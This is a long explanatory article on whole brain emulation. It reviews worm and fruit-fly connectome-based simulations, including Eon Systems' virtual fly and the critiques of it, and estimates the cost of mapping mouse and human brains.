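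BAAIWorm, a model that a Chinese team led by Lei Ma published in December 2024, simulates the feedback loop between the worm's nervous system, body and surroundings. A simulated food gradient stimulates the model's sensory neurons, the network drives 96 muscles, and the movement changes what the worm senses next. The virtual worm zigzags towards the food much as a real one does. When the team removed the model's synapses or gap junctions, its forward movement deteriorated.

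The model's neurons are very detailed, with 14 types of ion channel and compartments less than two micrometres long. Sources disagree on how many neurons it includes. *Lei Ma's Team Develops a Data-Driven Integrative Model of C. elegans*, from the National Biomedical Imaging Center, describes a simulation of all 302 neurons, whereas Zanichelli and colleagues count 136 and list the full network as work still to be done. Ma's team checked its single-neuron models against electrical recordings from five neurons and assigned parameters to the rest by grouping them with those five.

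The team had no measured strengths for the connections, so it used an optimisation program to adjust them until the activity of the simulated neurons rose and fell together in the same combinations as in real ones. The team did not require the strengths to be consistent with the known transmitters. The resulting correlations between neurons had a mean squared error of 0.076, so a typical one was off by about 0.28 on a scale from −1 to 1. Because the program was optimising for these correlations, the match shows that the model can fit the data, but not that its connections have the right strengths. The crawling is weak evidence too. *The digital sphinx* describes how other researchers trained a model containing a worm's network to walk in a fly's body. BAAIWorm also cannot learn. It zigzags in the same way however often it meets the food, whereas a real worm's response to a smell depends on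 what accompanied that smell before.

Another approach is to leave out the biology and train a program only to predict the recordings. In 2024 Quilee Simeon and colleagues pooled the neural activity of 284 worms and trained artificial neural networks to continue it. The predictions stayed accurate for 20 to 30 steps of about 0.7 seconds each. Based on how quickly errors shrank with more data, they estimated that reaching 180 steps, or about two minutes, would take recordings from some 8,400 worms.

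### Stimulating one neuron at a time

Until 2023, most large data sets on the worm's neural activity came from recording neurons without stimulating them. If two neurons become active together, one may be driving the other, or a third may be driving both. To tell these cases apart, Randi, Sharma and colleagues bred worms whose neurons respond to a pulse of light and glow when active (*Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, 2023). They held 113 worms still, stimulated a single neuron every 30 seconds for up to 40 minutes, and recorded the others.

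The atlas covers 23,433 pairs of neurons, 66 percent of all possible pairs in the head. In 1,310 of them, or 6 percent, the second neuron responded reliably enough to pass a strict statistical test. In many of the others, the responses varied too much to classify the pair either way.

Randi and colleagues then asked how well the anatomy predicted these responses. They built a model from the connectome, with strengths taken from the synapse counts and signs inferred from gene activity, and stimulated its neurons one by one. Pairs of neurons with a large predicted response did tend to respond more. But across all pairs the model's R², which is 1 for perfect agreement, was below zero, so guessing the average response every time would have been more accurate. Many pairs with a direct synapse between them showed no response, while others responded strongly when the model predicted almost nothing.

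Peptides explain part of the gap. The team repeated the experiment in 18 mutant worms that have trouble releasing peptides, and found 53 pairs of neurons that communicated in normal worms but not in the mutants. A neuron called RID, which has few and weak outgoing synapses, strongly affected three types of neuron that the anatomical model predicted would not respond to it. Those responses were weaker or absent in the mutants.

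The experiment has limits. The added genes made the worms sluggish: they averaged 0.02 to 0.03 millimetres a second, against 0.15 for normal worms. The anatomical model may also have failed partly because its assumptions about timing were wrong. But where neurons joined by a direct synapse showed no measurable response, the mismatch between wiring and activity does not depend on any model.

### Why one diagram fits many patterns of activity

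A network of two neurons is enough to show the problem. Suppose the connectome shows one synapse from A to B and one from B to A. At each time step, a neuron keeps a fraction *r* of its own activity and adds the other's activity multiplied by the strength of the synapse:

A(next) = *r* × A + *s* × B
B(next) = *r* × B + *u* × A

The connectome shows that *s* and *u* are not zero. It doesn't show their signs or the value of *r*, which is a property of the cells. The table below shows how three networks with this diagram respond to a brief stimulus to A. All the synapses have a strength of 0.5, and negative numbers mean activity below the resting level.

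| Step | *r* = 0.2, both synapses excite | *r* = 0.5, both synapses excite | *r* = 0.5, A excites B, B inhibits A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A = 1, B = 0 | A = 1, B = 0 | A = 1, B = 0 |
| 1 | A = 0.2, B = 0.5 | A = 0.5, B = 0.5 | A = 0.5, B = 0.5 |
| 2 | A = 0.29, B = 0.2 | A = 0.5, B = 0.5 | A = 0, B = 0.5 |
| 3 | A = 0.16, B = 0.19 | A = 0.5, B = 0.5 | A = −0.25, B = 0.25 |
| 4 | A = 0.12, B = 0.12 | A = 0.5, B = 0.5 | A = −0.25, B = 0 |

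The activity dies away if the cells are leaky, but if they are less leaky it stays at 0.5 indefinitely, so the network has a memory of the stimulus. If one synapse changes sign, the activity swings above and below the resting level as it fades. A worm has 302 neurons and thousands of synapses, so it has far more possible behaviours.

Recording only A for two steps would distinguish these three networks, and a researcher could then calculate B without measuring it. But if both synapses inhibit and *r* is 0.5, A stays at 0.5, as in the middle column, while B stays at −0.5. To distinguish these two networks, the researcher has to record B as well, or stimulate B and see whether A goes up or down. *Neuromodulation supports robust rhythmic pattern transitions in degenerate central pattern generators* (2026) calls it degeneracy when different parameters give the same output, and warns that cells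 that look alike when left alone can respond very differently to the same disturbance.

Beiran and Litwin-Kumar (2025), in *Predicting neural activity in connectome-constrained recurrent networks*, used pairs of artificial networks to study how many neurons researchers would have to record in a larger network. One network, the "teacher", stands for the brain. The other, the "student", has the same connections, but its neurons start with different properties, such as how strongly each responds to its input. A program adjusts those properties until the student reproduces the activity of a few recorded teacher neurons. The researchers then check whether the student also reproduces the activity of the unrecorded ones.

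A student network given the connectome predicted the activity of unrecorded neurons far better than chance after training on a small number of recorded ones. The number needed depended on the dimensionality of the activity, which is roughly how many independent patterns combine to produce it, and not on the size of the network. If the activity of 10,000 neurons is a mixture of only five patterns, a small sample can be enough to infer most of what the rest are doing. Students without the connectome failed to predict the unrecorded neurons. Two of the teachers had wiring from real fly circuits, but all of them were artificial networks that obeyed the same kind of equations as their students. A real worm's nervous system may not obey those equations, since peptides and changes in the worm's internal state also affect its activity.

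*Bridging the gap between the connectome and whole-brain activity in C. elegans*, a later study from the laboratory that produced the atlas, describes a model that allows connections only where the worm has synapses but learns their strengths from the atlas's recordings. In worms left out of the fitting, the model's predictions matched the measured responses 92 percent as well as repeated measurements matched each other. A model with scrambled wiring did much worse, and adding connections beyond the connectome brought no improvement.

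This substantially changes the lesson of 2023, because it shows that the wiring is very informative once experiments supply the connection strengths. Matthew Creamer, who worked on the model, told The Transmitter that peptides may still matter a great deal for particular connections, and that variation between worms could hide some of their effect. The model is also linear, so its response to two stimuli is always the sum of its responses to each. It therefore cannot represent a neuron that reacts only when two inputs arrive together.

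### Far off, or short of data

Forty years with a wiring diagram have not produced a faithful copy of the worm's 302 neurons, and a pessimist could conclude that a copy of the human brain's 86 billion is very far off. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at MIT who works on digital brains, concludes more narrowly in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that a wiring diagram alone does not hold enough information to simulate a brain.

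The other conclusion is that nobody had seriously tried. In *To reverse engineer an entire nervous system*, Haspel, Boyden and colleagues (2023) credit OpenWorm with a massive step in the right direction but write that "Data was the limiting factor all along." Researchers first used light to control the worm's neurons in 2005, and they had no reliable way to name each neuron in a recording until 2021. OpenWorm started a decade before that, using whatever measurements other laboratories had published. It also lacked money and organisation. Most grants paid for narrow questions, no single laboratory had all the necessary skills, and Stephen Larson, who led OpenWorm for many years, was still calling for a dedicated institute in 2021. Zanichelli and colleagues found in 2025 that no such organisation existed for the worm.

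The second account fits the record better. For most of those forty years the crucial measurements were impossible, and within about a year of the atlas's publication a model fitted to it was predicting responses in new animals. But this helps human emulation much less than worm emulation, because the data came from stimulating single neurons throughout the head of a living animal, which nobody can do in a person. Randi and colleagues also suggest that drifting peptides may suit a very small body, and that in larger brains they may act more slowly or over shorter relative distances. If so, the worm is an unusually hard case in one respect, since wiring could explain more of a mammal's fast activity than it does of a worm's.

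### Measuring the whole worm

Haspel and colleagues propose a systematic way to finish emulating the worm. They would treat each neuron and muscle cell as a function that turns the recent activity of its inputs into an output, regardless of the underlying chemistry. Experimenters would stimulate neurons one at a time and in combination, record the others, and train a model to learn all the functions. They would then connect the model to a simulated body.

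They estimate that one automated setup could process 50,000 worms a year, enough to test all of the roughly 90,000 pairs of neurons. That allows about ten minutes per worm. At the atlas's rate of one stimulus every 30 seconds, the setup could deliver about a million stimuli a year, or about 12 per pair. Combinations of three neurons are harder to cover. There are 4.5 million of them, so a single setup would need more than four years to test each one once. The model would have to predict the results for most combinations from those already tested.

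Deng would add the chemical signature of each connection and images of the whole animal's activity as it behaves. The images would fill a large gap, because the atlas covers only the heads of worms that could not move. OpenWorm has adopted the atlas for its own tests and names it in its *Master Reference List* as primary data for checking simulated activity.

Haspel and colleagues define success as a model that reacts to any stimulation as the real worm does and reproduces its behaviour under a range of conditions and disturbances. This is a much stricter test than crawling. Tuning the network to one behaviour would not be enough to pass, because experimenters could always choose a stimulus that the modeller had not seen. A model might still pass for an untrained worm but lack the learning rules that a minimal brain emulation needs. *Decomposed Linear Dynamical Systems (dLDS) models reveal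 instantaneous, context-dependent dynamic connectivity* points out that worms can learn within a minute and remember for up to a day. Some of the functions may therefore shift while experimenters are measuring them. Ten-minute sessions could catch the fastest of these changes. To test the slower ones, experimenters would have to train some worms, measure them again the next day, and see whether the model had predicted the difference.

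## The fruit fly, whose wiring diagram runs as a computer model

The fruit fly *Drosophila melanogaster* has over 400 times as many neurons as the worm, and it uses them to walk, fly, court, navigate and form long-term memories. Biologists can breed flies in which a beam of light switches one chosen type of neuron on or off. This makes the fly good for testing brain models, because researchers can check a prediction about a particular neuron in a living fly within weeks. They have also had a map of the fly's whole brain since 2024.

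### Two maps

In *Neuronal wiring diagram of an adult brain*, Dorkenwald, Matsliah and colleagues (2024) mapped the brain of one adult female fly. Their connectome has 139,255 neurons and 54.5 million synapses. Scientists, trained staff and volunteers spent about 33 person-years proofreading it, or roughly half an hour per neuron, compared with over 3.5 hours per neuron in the sample of human cortex.

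The map is less complete than the number of neurons suggests. Software detected around 130 million synapses in the images, but only about 42 percent of them join two proofread neurons. The sending side belongs to a proofread neuron in 94 percent of synapses, while the receiving side does in only 45 percent, because many synapses sit on fine twigs that nobody has reattached to their neurons. The share of synapses lost varies between brain regions, so the map can distort the relative strengths of connections. The images are also too coarse to show gap junctions.

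Strong connections mostly matched those in an earlier map of about half of another fly's brain, so one fly's wiring is a useful guide to another's. The main exception is the mushroom body, which flies need for learning about smells. Its principal neurons vary a lot from fly to fly.

A map of a male fly followed in *Cell* in September 2026. *A connectomics milestone* (Januszewski and Jain, 2026) describes it as the largest brain map so far by number of neurons. It has 166,691 neurons and about 125 million synapses, and it includes the ventral nerve cord, the fly's counterpart to a spinal cord. According to the preprint *Sexual dimorphism in the complete connectome* (Berg, Beckett and colleagues, 2025), seven electron microscopes took 13 months to image the tissue, and proofreading took 44 person-years. These microscopes produce very sharp images but work slowly. At the same rate, a human brain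 would take about 110 million microscope-years, several hundred times the estimates for faster machines.

Berg and colleagues compared the male and female maps and matched 7,205 types of neuron that look the same in both sexes and 114 that differ in shape. Another 262 types occur only in males and 69 only in females. A model of the fly brain therefore has to represent either a male or a female, at least for behaviour such as courtship.

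### Turning the map into a model

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues turned the female map into a model that runs on an ordinary computer, described in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing* (2024). The model includes 127,400 neurons and uses an earlier version of the map. *Network Statistics of the Whole-Brain Connectome of Drosophila* notes that most of the neurons missing from that version were light-sensing cells of the eye.

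Every neuron in the model is a "leaky integrate-and-fire" neuron, a point neuron whose voltage leaks back towards a resting level between inputs. Two equations describe this:

d*v*/d*t* = (*g* − (*v* − *V*₀)) / *T*

d*g*/d*t* = −*g* / *τ*

Here *v* is the neuron's voltage, *V*₀ is its resting level of −52 millivolts, and *g* is the effect of recent inputs, also in millivolts. In the first equation, *v* moves towards *V*₀ + *g* with a time constant *T* of 20 milliseconds. In the second, *g* fades with a time constant *τ* of 5 milliseconds. If *v* reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires, its voltage returns to −52 millivolts, and it cannot respond for 2.2 milliseconds.

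When a neuron fires, its spike reaches each of its targets 1.8 milliseconds later and changes the target's *g* by an amount *w*:

*w* = ± (number of synapses between the two neurons) × 0.275 millivolts

The model takes the number of synapses from the connectome and their sign (excitatory or inhibitory) from software that predicts each synapse's transmitter based on its appearance in the micrographs. Shiu and colleagues treated a neuron as inhibitory if the software assigned more than half of its output sites to the transmitters GABA or glutamate. They treated all other neurons as excitatory, even those that release the neuromodulators dopamine or serotonin.

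Suppose one neuron has 100 synapses onto another. A single spike raises the second neuron's *g* by 27.5 millivolts, but *g* decays before the voltage can rise that far. Solving the equations gives a peak voltage rise of about 4.3 millivolts, some 9 milliseconds after the spike arrives. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so one spike is not enough, but a second spike 10 milliseconds after the first would take the voltage over it. About 160 excitatory synapses would have to act at once to make a resting neuron fire.

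Every neuron in the model has the same resting level, threshold, two time constants and delays. In a real fly, these values differ between cell types, as does the effect of a single synapse. The team took nearly all of the values from earlier experiments and models. It tuned only the effect of a single synapse, choosing 0.275 millivolts so that strong stimulation of the sugar-sensing cells produced about 80 percent of the maximum firing in one motor neuron. This number sets how excitable the whole brain is, but contains no information about what each neuron does. Raising it by 30 percent reduced the model's accuracy from 91 to 88 percent, and lowering it by 30 percent reduced accuracy to 85 percent.

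One second of simulated activity takes about five minutes on a single processor thread, so computing power is no obstacle at this scale.

### From sugar to the proboscis

A hungry fly that tastes sugar extends its proboscis, the jointed tube it feeds through. Shiu and colleagues chose this response because the map contains the whole circuit, from the taste cells to the motor neurons.

Every neuron in the model is silent until something stimulates it. The program makes the sugar-sensing cells on one side of the proboscis tip fire at random moments, up to 200 times a second on average. Their fibres run into the lower part of the brain and excite a second layer of neurons, including one called G2N-1. Those excite others, and the signal reaches premotor neurons, which connect directly to motor neurons. One premotor neuron, Roundup, has an especially large effect on the motor neuron MN9. When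 MN9 fires, it lifts the rostrum, the largest of the proboscis's three segments. In living flies this route crosses only three or four synapses, according to *Taste quality and hunger interactions in a feeding sensorimotor circuit*.

The signal stays within a small part of the brain. 45 neurons respond when the sugar cells fire 10 times a second, and 455 respond when they fire 200 times a second. MN9 fires more strongly on the side opposite the sugar, which fits the way real flies bend the proboscis towards food. If the program also activates the cells that taste bitter substances, MN9 fires more slowly or stops firing.

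To find out which neurons matter, the team stimulated each of the 200 most responsive ones on its own, then silenced each in turn while the sugar cells were firing. The team found 47 neurons that respond to sugar and can drive MN9 by themselves. For 14 of these, silencing the neuron cut MN9's firing by at least a fifth. Most of the effects were larger when the sugar signal was weak, presumably because a strong signal can reach the motor neuron by other routes.

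The team also shuffled the connection strengths at random, keeping the overall mix of strong and weak ones the same. The real wiring activated MN9 in every run, but the shuffled wiring did so in only one of 100 runs. The response to sugar therefore depends on the fly's actual wiring, not just the network's size.

### What the 91 and 95 percent measured

One widely circulated accuracy figure for this model, 91 percent, comes from Shiu and colleagues, who compared 164 of the model's predictions with experiments on living flies. Most of the predictions answered yes-or-no questions, such as whether a neuron responds to water or whether activating it extends the proboscis. The figure does not measure how closely the model's firing rates match a fly's, and the team considers those rates unlikely to be accurate. The predictions covered only feeding and the grooming of the antennae, so the figure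 also does not measure how much of a fly's behaviour the model reproduces.

A large share of the 164 came from one experiment. For each of 106 types of neuron, the team bred flies in which red light activates that type, and watched whether the rostrum moved. The model had predicted movement for 11 types, and 10 of them produced it. Of the 95 types for which it had predicted no movement, 4 moved the rostrum anyway. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95 percent.

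Only 14 of the 106 types moved the rostrum, so always predicting no movement would have been right 87 percent of the time. More impressively, the model identified 10 of the 14 and wrongly predicted movement for only one other type. Shiu and colleagues acknowledge the imbalance and report that accuracy falls to 84 percent without this experiment.

The other figure appears in a March 2026 announcement by Alex Wissner-Gross, a co-founder of the San Francisco company Eon Systems. The announcement, which Human Progress reposted as *The first multi behavior brain upload*, says the 2024 model "predicted motor behavior at 95% accuracy". That may refer to the experiment with 106 types. The scientific paper also contains figures of 95 percent, but they measure how often the model's predictions stayed the same when the team changed an assumption, such as the strength of inhibition.

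Some of the correct predictions were surprising, which makes them better evidence than the percentages. The model predicted that taste cells called Ir94e would suppress feeding on weak sugar but not on strong sugar. Experiments confirmed both, although biologists had thought these cells attracted flies to mildly salty food. In the grooming circuit, two groups of touch-sensitive cells have 103 and 78 synapses onto the same neuron, but the model correctly predicted that only the first group would activate it strongly. In the model, three inhibitory neurons cancel the second group's effect, which the direct connections alone don't show.

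Some of the model's errors seem to come from biology it leaves out. In living flies, activating a neuron called Phantom extends the proboscis, but in the model it does nothing. Phantom probably works by inhibiting another inhibitory neuron, which releases the rest of the circuit. Every neuron in the model is silent at rest, so there is nothing to inhibit. The model also underestimated the role of a neuron called Usnea, which seems to depend on peptides that the model doesn't include. The team had to assume that glutamate always inhibits, although in flies it can also excite. When they assumed the opposite, bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model, and the false alarm rate in the 106-type experiment rose from 1 to 16 percent.

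These results look much better than those from the worm, where a model with connection strengths based on synapse counts did worse than guessing the average response. Part of the difference is that the worm experiments measured the size of responses throughout the head, whereas the fly team mostly tested whether a neuron would respond, in two circuits that biologists already knew well. Those circuits are also short and run mainly in one direction. Shiu and colleagues cite the worm results when they warn that their model will do badly wherever many signals bypass the synapses.

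The model also falls well short of a minimal brain emulation. Its neurons have no compartments, it has no neuromodulators, and its connections never change. It responds to sugar the same way whether the fly is starving or full, unless somebody adjusts the inputs by hand.

### Training a model to see

Instead of giving every neuron the same properties, researchers can work out the missing values from what the circuit does. *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system* (Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues, 2024) does this for the part of the fly's brain that detects movement.

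Their network has 45,669 neurons of 64 types. They assembled its wiring from maps of small pieces of the visual system and repeated the pattern across the eye, which works because a fly's eye has hundreds of nearly identical units. The connectome gave the number of synapses, and gene activity showed, for most of them, whether they excite or inhibit. They did not know each neuron type's resting voltage or response speed, or the strength of a single synapse between each pair of connected types. Because all neurons of a type share the same values, they had to find only 734 numbers. A network of the same size with no known wiring would have had over two billion unknowns.

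The team found the numbers by training the network on clips from an animated film. A second, smaller network used the activity of the first network's neurons to estimate how each part of the picture was moving. A program then adjusted the 734 numbers, along with the smaller network, to reduce the errors in these estimates. Detecting movement requires comparing two moments, but the smaller network received the activity from only one instant at a time, so the model of the fly's circuit had to make the comparison.

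The team trained the model 50 times, never using recordings from real neurons, and compared the ten best models with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Together, the ten correctly predicted whether a neuron responds more strongly to light getting brighter or darker for all 32 types where the answer is known. They also identified T4 and T5 neurons as motion detectors and correctly predicted their preferred directions of motion.

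Both the wiring and the training were necessary for accurate predictions. Models with the full wiring but random values for the unknown parameters correctly predicted the preference for light or dark but predicted direction poorly. Trained models given only which types of neuron connect, without the detailed pattern, predicted activity poorly.

Lappalainen and colleagues also tested the method on artificial networks that recognise handwritten digits, where they could check the predicted activity of each neuron against the true activity. When each network had only 10 percent of its possible connections, a copy trained on the same task reproduced the activity of individual neurons with a median correlation of 0.85. With 80 percent of the connections, the correlation fell to 0.38. Sparse wiring leaves fewer ways to do the task, and brains are sparsely wired. If the copy also received rough estimates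 of the connection strengths, the correlation was above 0.9 at every density.

For whole brain emulation, this is a promising way to replace measurements that nobody can make, but it requires knowing what the circuit is for, so a copy made this way depends on some understanding of the brain. Biologists have that knowledge for motion detection in the fly, but for most of the human cortex they could not write down a task to train on.

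Good performance on the task is also weak evidence of which solution the real brain uses. The neuron T4c preferred upward movement in some of the 50 models, as it does in flies, but downward movement in others, probably because the smaller network had learned to interpret the reversed signal. The two groups' average errors were 5.297 and 5.316, a difference of less than half a percent. A single recording from a living T4c neuron would rule out the wrong group and establish the properties of two of the neurons that feed into T4c.

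### Eon's virtual fly

In March 2026 Eon Systems, which hopes to model a mouse next, released a video of a virtual fly controlled by a brain model. The fly walks towards food, stops to clean its antennae when virtual dust settles on them, then walks on and eats. The company's chief executive, Michael Andregg, announced it on 8 March with the words "We've uploaded a fruit fly." His post, Andregg (2026), *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, reports "91% behavior accuracy" and lists four ingredients: the connections, their strengths, a map of which neurons excite or inhibit, and leaky integrate-and-fire neurons.

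Two days later the company published a technical account, Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Its authors include Philip Shiu, who had led the 2024 study and was now Eon's head of engineering. They describe a loop with four parts:

1. An event in the virtual world activates particular sensory neurons in the brain model. Sugar on a leg activates taste cells, and dust activates touch-sensitive cells in the antennae.
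2. The brain model runs for 15 milliseconds of simulated time.
3. The program reads the activity of a few output neurons and converts it into simple commands, such as "walk faster" or "turn left".
4. The body carries out the commands for 15 milliseconds, which changes what the fly senses, and the loop starts again.

Most of the output neurons are descending neurons, which carry signals from the brain to the nerve cord. DNa01 and DNa02 control steering, oDN1 sets the forward speed, and others start grooming. Feeding depends on MN9, the motor neuron from the 2024 study. The body is NeuroMechFly, an existing model with 87 joints, based on an X-ray scan of a fly.

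| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Wiring and relative strengths of connections | The connectome |
| Whether each neuron excites or inhibits | Software predictions of its transmitter |
| Properties of the neurons | Earlier studies, with the same values for all neurons |
| Vision | The model by Lappalainen and colleagues, trained to detect movement |
| How strongly each event drives the sensory neurons | Set by hand |
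| How strongly each output neuron drives the body | Set by hand |
| Leg movements for walking | Controllers trained separately to imitate real flies |
| Nerve cord | Left out |

Andregg's four ingredients cover only the first three rows. The 91 percent matches the 2024 figure for a brain model without a body. Eon's technical account gives no measurement of how accurately the virtual fly behaves.

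That account is much more cautious than the announcement. In it, Eon calls the visual activity "decorative" because it has little influence on what the fly does. The company says that it chose the links between brain and body somewhat arbitrarily, that 15 milliseconds may be too slow for some behaviours, and that internal states, hormones and learning are largely missing. A real fly has over 1,000 descending neurons, many of which work in groups, and the virtual fly uses only a handful. Eon compares these neurons to the steering wheel and pedals of a car, which let someone predict where the car will go without modelling the engine. The company also warns against taking the result as proof that structure alone can reproduce all of a fly's behaviour.

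Neuroscientists objected mainly to the word "uploaded". Srinivas Turaga, a senior author of the visual model, said in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to NeuroMechFly in this way might produce a walking fly. Carboncopies Foundation's *No, a Fruit Fly has not been uploaded* argues that the body model hides the brain model's failures. The controllers already handle walking and balance, so they can turn even a badly timed signal into a normal step. The virtual world is also so simple that there may be only one sensible thing to do at any moment, in which case a short list of rules could produce the same video. Carboncopies adds that the glowing brain activity in the video comes from the visual model, while a different model steers the fly.

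Shiu conceded part of this to The Transmitter, saying that the virtual fly "is not a full blown copy of a fly" and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model.

The critics are right about walking. The connectome does not coordinate the six legs, and the virtual fly would walk in much the same way if the speed command came from a random number generator. Their case is weaker for feeding, because the 2024 experiment with shuffled wiring showed that the path from sugar to MN9 depends on the real connections. The brain model may therefore help determine when the fly eats or grooms. To find out how much, Eon would have to compare the virtual fly with an identical one whose wiring is shuffled, and its account describes no such test.

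Leaving out the nerve cord matters more than the comparison with a car suggests. *Distributed control circuits across a brain-and-cord connectome*, a study of another female fly published in *Nature* in June 2026, found that motor neurons are influenced mainly by sensory neurons in the same part of the body. Much of a leg's control therefore takes place in local loops, which Eon replaced with trained software. Modellers could now restore those loops using the wiring in this map and the male one, but they would still have to find out how the motor neurons act on the muscles.

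### A worm's wiring in a fly's body

About two weeks after Eon's announcement, Bing Wen Brunton of the University of Washington and her colleagues posted *The digital sphinx*, an experiment designed to show how little a realistic walk can prove. They put a model of the worm's network into a virtual fly. The worm has no legs, and it has fewer neurons in total than a fly has motor neurons for its legs.

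The researchers connected signals from the virtual fly's joints to the worm's sensory neurons at random. An artificial neural network converted the activity of the worm's motor neurons into forces on the fly's six legs. The researchers trained this network by reinforcement learning, a trial-and-error method that rewarded it for matching the recorded leg movements of real flies. They did not change the worm's wiring or the properties of its neurons. After training, the virtual fly walked very realistically.

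All of the learning took place in the artificial network, which was flexible enough to turn almost any sufficiently varied activity into walking. An emulation can't be judged by its behaviour under these conditions, because the trained part can compensate for flaws in the brain model. The more of the system its builders train to produce a behaviour, the less evidence that behaviour provides about the rest of the system.

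The experiment differs from Eon's. The Transmitter reports that Eon also used reinforcement learning to join its parts, but the company describes controllers trained by imitation and links set by hand. In the sphinx, the rhythm of the worm's network feeds into every step, whereas Eon's controllers produce the steps and receive only general commands. Eon's brain model therefore contributes even less to the walk than the worm's network does. But Eon's model also chooses when to stop and groom, and the sphinx experiment did not test anything like that.

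Three reviewers for the journal *eLife* found the demonstration vivid and the warning justified, but criticised the team for doing so little to support the warning. The team claimed that a randomly connected network would have worked just as well but did not test one. One reviewer asked for comparisons with a random network, the worm's connectome with its connections shuffled, and some other simple system that changes over time. Without these comparisons, nobody can say whether the worm's wiring helped or was irrelevant.

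The worm's network might have helped because walking and a worm's crawling are both rhythmic. Two reviewers pointed out that training may have found and used a real rhythm in the worm's circuits. The result would still be a bad emulation of a fly, but it would not be meaningless. It might also apply only to rhythmic movement. One reviewer suspected that the worm's network would be much harder to train for a task such as navigating by sight.

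The same reviewer asked how the team could have discovered that its model was useless if it had not already known. If the team had used a fly's connectome and connected the senses correctly, but still had the neurons' properties wrong, the walk would have looked equally good. Another reviewer noted that the warning applies to Eon's model and to many other published models of animals that rely on training.

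The other fly models suggest some answers. Lappalainen and colleagues restricted the trained part so that it could not do the task alone, then compared the model's neurons with recordings not used in training. Shiu and colleagues shuffled the wiring, and they predicted the effects of switching particular neurons on or off before testing those predictions in flies. A model that had only learned to produce the right movements would not be expected to pass these tests.

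Carboncopies wants emulations to meet similar standards. It would check, for example, whether a virtual fly has a real fly's internal compass, a group of neurons whose activity tracks the direction the fly is facing. It would also check whether an upload has a particular individual's memories. The roadmap proposes training an animal, scanning it and testing whether the copy remembers, and a fly would suit this test. Smell memories depend on the mushroom body, where wiring differs most between flies, so researchers could not fill gaps in the scan with data from other flies.

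## Mouse and human-scale brain simulations

Nobody has mapped the whole brain of any mammal at the level of synapses, but several teams have run networks with as many neurons as a mouse's cortex, and two have matched the number in a human brain. A simulation of that size does not need a map, because a program can generate the connections from statistics. Mapping and simulation have so far been largely separate undertakings in mammals, whereas researchers studying the fly made the map first and then simulated the brain from it.

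### Two cubic millimetres of cortex

The largest detailed map of mouse brain tissue as of 2025 covers a block of visual cortex. MICrONS Explorer, the project's website, gives its dimensions as 1.4 by 0.87 by 0.84 millimetres, or about one cubic millimetre. The block contains more than 200,000 cells, about 120,000 of them neurons, and software found 523 million synapses in it. According to *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics* (2024), a mouse brain is around 500 cubic millimetres, so the block is about 0.2 percent of the whole. People have proofread only a small fraction of its neurons.

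The map's advantage over those of the fly is that researchers can compare a neuron's connections with its recorded activity. The MICrONS Consortium first recorded around 75,000 neurons while the mouse was awake and looking at natural and artificial images, then mapped the same tissue (*Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex*, 2025). Zanichelli and colleagues call such paired data exceptionally rare.

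The human sample is also about a cubic millimetre, from the temporal cortex. Google and Harvard researchers released it in 2021. It contains about 16,000 neurons, and people had fully proofread 104 of them (0.65 percent) by 2025. *From Pixels to Minds* (Jain and Lichtman, 2026) puts the sample at one-millionth of a human brain and reports that some pairs of neurons were connected much more strongly than anyone expected, and that some axons, the outgoing fibres of neurons, form knots. Generating a model's wiring from average statistics would have left out both features.

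Neither block can be simulated the way the fly's brain was. If nobody has proofread a neuron, the software may have cut off part of it or joined it to a neighbour. Many axons in each block also come from cells outside it, so a modeller would have to invent their signals. Larger blocks reduce this problem, and current projects aim for 10 cubic millimetres, about 2 percent of a mouse's brain.

### The price of a mouse connectome

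In 2023 the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, published a plan for mapping all 70 million neurons of a mouse. According to Asimov Press, the plan estimated that imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, proofreading would cost $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project would take up to 17 years. Wellcome's *Scaling up connectomics*, its summary of the plan, puts the proofreading at about 100,000 person-years. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is almost three hours per neuron.

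A mouse connectome could now be mapped in about five years for $100 million, according to an Asimov Press essay. Most of the savings over an earlier estimate have to come from proofreading, which made up more than 95 percent of that estimate.

Expansion microscopy, which swells the tissue, makes the images cheaper to collect. It also shows labelled proteins, and protein barcodes depend on this.

E11 Bio (2024), a nonprofit research organisation, developed the barcodes. Each neuron receives genes for a random mixture of marker proteins, which it then makes throughout its branches. Antibodies reveal which proteins are present. With 20 proteins, each either present or absent, there are 2²⁰ combinations, or about a million. If software loses track of a fibre and finds two nearby loose ends with the same combination, they very probably belong to the same neuron. However, neurons have to make the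 proteins while they are alive, so barcoding a person's brain would mean delivering foreign genes to it before death, which is much harder to propose than scanning a donated brain.

The third advance is better software for tracing and checking neurons, such as Google's PATHFINDER. At the speed Asimov Press reports, proofreading a mouse brain would take 7.4 million hours, or about 3,700 person-years if those are hours of human work. Wellcome's figure is 27 times higher. But Wellcome's estimates imply a cost of $70,000 to $210,000 per person-year, so the proofreading alone would still cost at least $260 million. To meet the $100 million target, the barcodes would have to remove most of the remaining work, or the software would have to improve further.

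Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the original worm connectome cost $16,500 per neuron in 2025 dollars and that recent work on zebrafish larvae costs roughly $100 per neuron, a 165-fold fall in about 40 years. At $100 per neuron, mapping a mouse brain would cost $7 billion. The $100 million plan allows about $1.40 per neuron, which requires another 70-fold fall. Mouse neurons are also larger and more branched than those of a fish larva.

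That is possible, since the new methods target the most expensive step. But although different projects had separately demonstrated fast expansion microscopy, fine resolution and barcodes, in 2025 Zanichelli and colleagues still described combining them as a promise. Even if the plan succeeds, a human connectome would cost around $240 billion at the same price per cubic millimetre.

### The Blue Brain and Human Brain Projects

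In 2005, Henry Markram started the Blue Brain Project at EPFL without waiting for a connectome, using an IBM Blue Gene supercomputer. The plan was to simulate a small piece of rat cortex in great biological detail, then extend the method to a whole rodent brain and eventually to a human one. In a 2009 talk, Markram said that scientists could build a human brain within ten years.

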